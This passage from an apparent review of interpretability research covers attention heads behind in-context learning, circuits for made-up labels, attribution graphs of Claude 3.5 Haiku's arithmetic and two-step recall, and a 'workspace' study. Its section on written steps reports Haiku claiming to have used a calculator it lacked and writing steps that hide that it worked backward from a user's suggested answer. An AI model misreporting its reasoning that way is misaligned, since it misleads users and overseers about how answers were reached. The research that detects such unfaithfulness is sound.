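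The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on correct answers and chose induction heads only for where they attend. They chose the heads and measured the damage on separate tasks, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The result is still good evidence against the view that larger models learn from examples mostly by copying what followed an earlier match.

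Part of the earlier disagreement was about what to measure. Studies that emphasised induction heads had often measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did. A head can therefore help a model use a long text without helping it much to learn a task from examples.

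Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no induction heads developed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, with the induction score falling as they take on more functions. They find this second explanation less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms in-context learning a lot.

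Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Function-vector heads therefore can't explain the early stage of in-context learning, whatever they contribute to the finished model.

### Recognising a task and learning it

A model that labels film reviews from examples has to recognise that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and work out which reviews get which label. Earlier researchers called these task recognition and task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads responsible for each.

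Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, $u_y$ the direction that the unembedding uses to score label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space spanned by these label directions. If $y^*$ is the correct label and the average runs over the wrong labels $y'$, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{\mathrm{average}_{y'}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}.$$

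Suppose "positive", the correct label, has the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and "negative" has the direction $(0, 1, 0)$. A head that writes $(3, 3, 0)$ has a recognition score of about 4.2, but its learning score is 0 because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes $(1, -1, 0)$ has a lower recognition score, about 1.4, but its learning score is also about 1.4 because it separates the two labels.

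Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the model answered with one of the labels only about 20% of the time, down from nearly 100%, and accuracy fell as well. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the model still mostly answered with one of the labels. The first result is partly built into the method, because the recognition heads it removes are those that write most strongly to the labels. But they also scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, as expected, while removing the recognition heads still lowered performance substantially.

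This distinction helps explain why function vectors work so well on some tasks. When the researchers added the recognition heads' outputs to prompts without examples, accuracy rose to about the level with examples. These heads mainly indicate the possible answers, so the model must already be able to classify reviews as positive or negative and need only an indication of what kind of answer to give. In Adler and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a vector made GPT-2 small name capital cities, but almost never the right one. When the model had to write a positive or negative film review, the learning heads' outputs worked better than those of the recognition heads.

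Yang and colleagues also found that removing induction heads was costly, mostly because the model stopped answering with one of the labels. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but the two groups removed different heads. Yin and Steinhardt's low-impact result is for induction heads after sparing the top function-vector heads, and without that exception they also found more damage than from random heads. The tasks differ too. In classification, the right label has usually appeared in the examples, so copying earlier labels is a good way to stay within the set of possible answers. It doesn't help much when the answer is a capital that appears nowhere in the prompt. (Yang and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, but the reported overlap is only 0–15%. It is the scores that are correlated.)

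### Known tasks and new ones

If a function vector only selects among tasks the model has already learned, it shouldn't help with a new task. Researchers can't easily test this in a large language model, because they rarely know which tasks were in its training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which they controlled the number of tasks.

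Each task was a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each of ten symbols following each of the others. The network saw a sequence from one of $K$ chains and had to predict the next symbol. It could either memorise all $K$ tables and use the one that the sequence came from, or count how often each symbol had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Counting works for any chain, including new ones.

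The networks used a different circuit for each method. For counting, they formed an induction head. For memorised chains, they formed something close to a task vector. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the last MLP combines the average with the current symbol to make a prediction:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

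When the researchers patched $\varphi$ from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted according to the first chain's table.

The formula also implies that the network must combine the members of each pair nonlinearly before it averages, or the average won't capture which symbols were paired. Suppose the code for a pair were just a sum of separate codes for its members, $\lambda(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)$. The average would then depend only on how often each symbol occurs, apart from small effects at the ends. "ABABABAB" and "AABBAABB" would have almost the same average, although A is always followed by B in the first but not in the second. Likewise, the prompts "hot: cold, tall: short" and "hot: short, tall: cold" contain the same words, so adding up a separate vector for each word couldn't distinguish opposites from mismatched pairs.

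Which circuit formed depended on the number of chains, $K$. The network memorised the chains when there were fewer than about 94. With more, it first formed an induction head, then gradually switched to memorising them if training went on long enough. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains this switch never happens, however long training lasts. The estimate is uncertain because they extrapolated it from how quickly the time to memorise grows with $K$, and it applies only to this small architecture.

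The bottleneck is probably how well the network can store and distinguish the chains. Identifying one of 7,000 chains takes about 13 bits, which isn't much for a vector with 64 entries, but the network also has to recognise each chain from a sequence and store its table in the weights.

In the intermediate range, the order of events resembles what Yin and Steinhardt saw in the Pythia models, where induction heads also came first. Gibson and colleagues also found that in some architectures the circuit with the averaged vector can handle new chains, so it is probably too simple to say that function vectors retrieve memorised tasks and induction heads handle new ones.

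### A circuit for made-up labels

Large models can also learn mappings that they can't have memorised. If a prompt labels pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", the model has to get that pairing from the examples. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters do this. In Qwen3-4B, the main steps are:

1. At each label in the examples, about 20 heads in the middle layers add the class of the sentence before it. The vector at "bar" then contains both the label and the information that its sentence was unpleasant.
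2. At the end of the prompt, two heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 "reader" heads in later layers attend to the labels whose sentences had the same class, and copy those labels.
4. Heads in the last six layers and MLPs help turn what the readers collected into scores for the answer. About two dozen other heads lower the score of the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour.

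The readers work much like induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of an identical token.

Patching supports the separation between class and label. The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong one's by about 2.7. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching only the keys at the label tokens in the readers' layers lowered it by 2.35. When the labels were exchanged instead, the effect came mainly through the values. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class hardly changed the answer.

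In this mechanism, the pairings stay at the labels, and the readers retrieve them after the model has classified the new sentence. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model first compresses the examples into one vector and then stops using them. With only two classes, a single vector could in principle hold both pairings, but it would have to store more with each arbitrary pairing added to the prompt, whereas a lookup can leave each pairing at its label.

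Gao and Gao then tested how much of the behaviour their circuit reproduces. They kept 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from similar prompts. They report that the circuit keeps about 60% of the margin:

| Labels | Full model | 79 heads in the circuit | Random heads, about as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, such as "zorp" | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
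| Symbols, such as "foo" | 0.55 | 0.27 | −0.10 |

These figures imply 59% for the rare words but only 49% for the symbols. The researchers also replaced the other heads only at the end of the prompt. Every head could still help to store the examples at the labels, so the test covers only how the model reads them. The result also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs. With average outputs from ordinary text, a 67-head version of the circuit did no better than random heads or no heads at all.

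When Gao and Gao expanded the circuit to 189 heads, its margin rose to 1.26 nats above the full model's for rare words and 0.89 above for symbols. They take this as a sign that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. But Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness in GPT-2 small by the size of the gap between the circuit's margin and the full model's, and by that measure the larger circuit is worse than the smaller one. It probably overshoots because it leaves out some heads that normally suppress the answer.

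### Why a few heads can trigger work that many heads do

Ten heads were enough to make a function vector in GPT-J, whereas reading made-up labels in Qwen takes a hundred or more. The two counts measure different things. A function vector selects a task, which takes little information. Todd and colleagues used just over 40 tasks, and picking one of 40 takes fewer than six bits. The weights already store which city is the capital of which country, and the later heads and MLPs that retrieve it are present in every forward pass, so the vector only has to change what they do.

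Gao and Gao found a clear example of a small signal that controls many heads. Until some label has occurred at least twice, the readers in Qwen put little attention on the labels and most of it on the first token of the prompt, from which they copy little useful information. A single direction at the end of the prompt indicates that a label has repeated, and it reduces the readers' attention to the first token.

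Softmax makes this an effective switch. If a prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ match the new sentence, the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels is roughly

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N - n) + e^{L_0}},$$

where $L$ is the attention score of a matching label, $L_0$ is that of the first token, and the other labels have a score of 0. (This leaves out the remaining tokens.) Take made-up values of $N = 4$, $n = 2$, $L = 2$ and $L_0 = 5$. The reader gives the matching labels 9% of its attention. If the signal lowers $L_0$ to 2, that rises to 61%. In Qwen, adding the signal lowered the first token's score relative to a matching label's by 1.75 to 3.65 in three of the strongest readers. One direction can do this in many heads at once because they all compute their queries from the same vector.

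This signal indicates only that there is something to read, so it is not a function vector. But it shows that one added vector can have a large effect without carrying out the task. The expected route was through the readers' queries, but only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passed through the queries of the 20 readers that the researchers tested.

Carrying out the task takes many heads, partly because each one has little influence on the output. No head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs contributions from at least seven. Amplifying a few readers also didn't make up for losing the rest. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of 20 readers, the margin for rare-word labels fell by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the other three by four still left it 0.46 nats below normal, and multiplying by eight made it worse.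 The 17 readers must therefore supply information that the other three lack, and Gao and Gao don't know why training spread it over so many heads.

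## Computation inside the model, in written steps and in external tools

If someone asks a chatbot for 36 + 59 and gets 95, the addition could have happened in any of three places:

| Where the addition happens | What a complete log shows | What happens in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | "95" straight after the question | The network works out 95 before it outputs a token |
| Written steps | "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", and so on, then "95" | Each pass does a smaller sum and reads earlier results from the text |
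| A tool | A request to a calculator, its result, then "95" | The network writes the request and later copies the result |

A product that hides the steps and the tool calls would show the user the same "95" each time. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the word "harness" for the ordinary program that builds a model's prompts, calls tools and processes the model's answers. A log from the harness shows whether a calculator ran, but not whether written steps helped produce the answer, because the network might already have computed it before writing them.

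The three cases in the earlier sections all concern computation within the forward pass. Othello-GPT outputs only moves, GPT-2 small's choice of name comes from the logits at one position, and most of the function-vector tests scored only the first token of the answer. None of these models had a harness or a calculator. Othello-GPT's input is only a list of moves, so it can't have copied the board from there.

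### How many steps fit in one pass

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit by comparison with a looping network, which updates a state by repeating one operation, $s_{k+1} = g(s_k)$. A network with $L$ layers can repeat the operation up to $L$ times if each repetition fits in one layer.

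A longer prompt doesn't help. As in Othello-GPT, attention heads can read only what earlier layers wrote, so no path from the input to the prediction passes through more than $L$ layers. Writing does help, because the output of the last layer becomes a token that the first layer can read in the next pass. If the model writes $n$ tokens before its answer, the longest path has

$$D = (n + 1)\,L$$

layers. GPT-2 small has 12, so writing ten tokens first would raise the maximum from 12 to 132.

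A written token passes little information to later forward passes. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, whereas the residual stream has 768 entries. Later passes can also read activations from earlier positions, but this information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result that first appears in the last layer can return to the first layer only as a token.

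This limit applies to the number of steps that depend on each other, not the size of the task. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven dependent steps, but adding them in pairs takes three rounds of parallel additions. Othello-GPT seems to process long games in a similar way, by applying many rules in parallel.

In practice, a model may fail at a computation that needs far fewer steps than it has layers, because the components for those steps must also come in the right order. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models sometimes get two-step questions wrong because they reach the second step too late, in layers that lack the mechanism for it.

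### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with a network that is easier to read, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large set of learned features, few of which are active at once. But it learns to reproduce what the MLPs output. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^{\ell}$ and the estimated MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

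$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

For each prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. A feature's input is then exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Feature $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. The researchers remove the minor ones and group similar features by hand.

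The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Researchers test it by changing the features in Haiku itself and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### 36 + 59 inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has several parallel paths. In one, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these determine the answer, since 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

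Between the digits and their sum are what the researchers call lookup-table features, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The network can't do without something like them. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution $p$ from the first number plus a contribution $q$ from the second. Now suppose one feature should respond whenever two digits add up to 5. Since

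$$[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)],$$

a feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which are wrong. (The same kind of obstacle kept linear probes from reading the colours of Othello discs.) The network first needs narrower features for particular pairs, and can then combine those that give the same sum.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting features to the negative of their normal values. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against reading too much into the exact digits.

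The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, in citations of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result would be unlikely if the model had only memorised a list of sums.

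Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. But the graph for the "95" in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, including the rough estimate of the whole sum. They explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. The model also gave the explanation after the answer, so it can't have done the addition there.

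### Two steps of recall

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

The graph shows both a two-step route and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To test this route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the model's representation of the state must affect which capital it names.

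### The workspace study

Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are. Gurnee and colleagues tested intermediate steps on larger sets of prompts, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They estimated how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

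$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the unembedding gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. This also gives each word a direction in the residual stream, which the researchers can edit.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in the ranking at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model answered "6". On 50 two-step questions, these swaps made the new answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

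The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the exchange would be little evidence of an intermediate step. But exchanging the intermediate words took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which fits a model that finds the animal first and then the number of legs.

In one calculation by Opus 4.5, each step that depended on an earlier result happened in later layers. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model answered 49 without writing any intermediate steps. With the layers numbered from 0 to 100, 21 reached the top of the ranking at around layer 71, 42 reached it about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the last few layers. Patching confirmed that the model used the values at those depths. At that spacing, few more operations would fit, though a different calculation might use the layers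 more efficiently.

The researchers call these representations a workspace, after a theory that conscious access in the brain depends on a shared store that many processes can read. They take no position on whether the models experience anything. They also found that much of the computation bypasses the workspace. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage with a question or instruction, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace at the tokens of the question or instruction. This changed the model's answers about the language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

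### When written steps do the work

Written steps can extend a model's computation, but only if later passes use them. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it apparently can't compute internally. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.

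In the third case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the prompt mentioned that a person had got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it got this by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by 5, although its written steps started with the cosine and ended with the answer. Changing the suggested answer changed the written steps to match, whereas similar suggestions didn't change the final answer to the square-root problem.

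A model can also compute something unrelated to what it is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared in the ranking, followed some layers later by "seven".

In a more direct comparison of written steps with computation inside the forward pass, they removed the ten strongest workspace directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output, and tested the model on school maths problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. They suggest that writing the steps reduces how much the model has to hold internally. This is plausible given the depth limit, but answering at once is also harder, and any damage may reduce performance more when a model is already near its limit.

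### How much of the models this explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why a head attended to a particular position. That question was central to explaining how GPT-2 small chooses a name in the indirect-object task.

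Ameisen and colleagues report that the replacement network for a small 18-layer model, not Haiku, predicts the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude the easy ones.

The workspace accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations, but the exchanges show that a small component can have a large effect on behaviour. The method can only identify concepts that are a single token, and it often fails. In a test of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, exchanging one item for another produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. It worked worst for numbers. All three studies come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on its closed models, although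 Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and a version of the method for open models.

### Models that have tools

Language models can do some calculations without a tool, though some people think they can't. Haiku added 36 and 59 with no calculator available, and changing particular features changed its answer in ways that mostly fit the proposed mechanism. Even a model that uses a calculator has to work out which numbers to enter, because the harness can only pass on what the model writes. Models do need tools, or many written steps, for some calculations, such as finding a cosine.

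Haiku's ability to do arithmetic internally also doesn't show that a deployed assistant does it that way. The experiments here used prompts without tools, and most looked at one short answer. They don't measure how often a model with a code interpreter uses it, or how much of the work the model has already done before using it. Beckmann and Queloz's advice to look at mechanisms task by task applies to models with tools as well.

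A model might work out that a sum is 95 and still send it to a calculator, so counting tool calls wouldn't show whether the model did the sum itself. A better experiment would have the calculator return a wrong result, such as 85. If the model repeated 85, its final answer would have come from the tool, but it might still have computed 95 first. To find out, researchers would have to look for a representation of 95 in the activations before the result came back, then edit that representation to see whether the model became more likely to answer 85.
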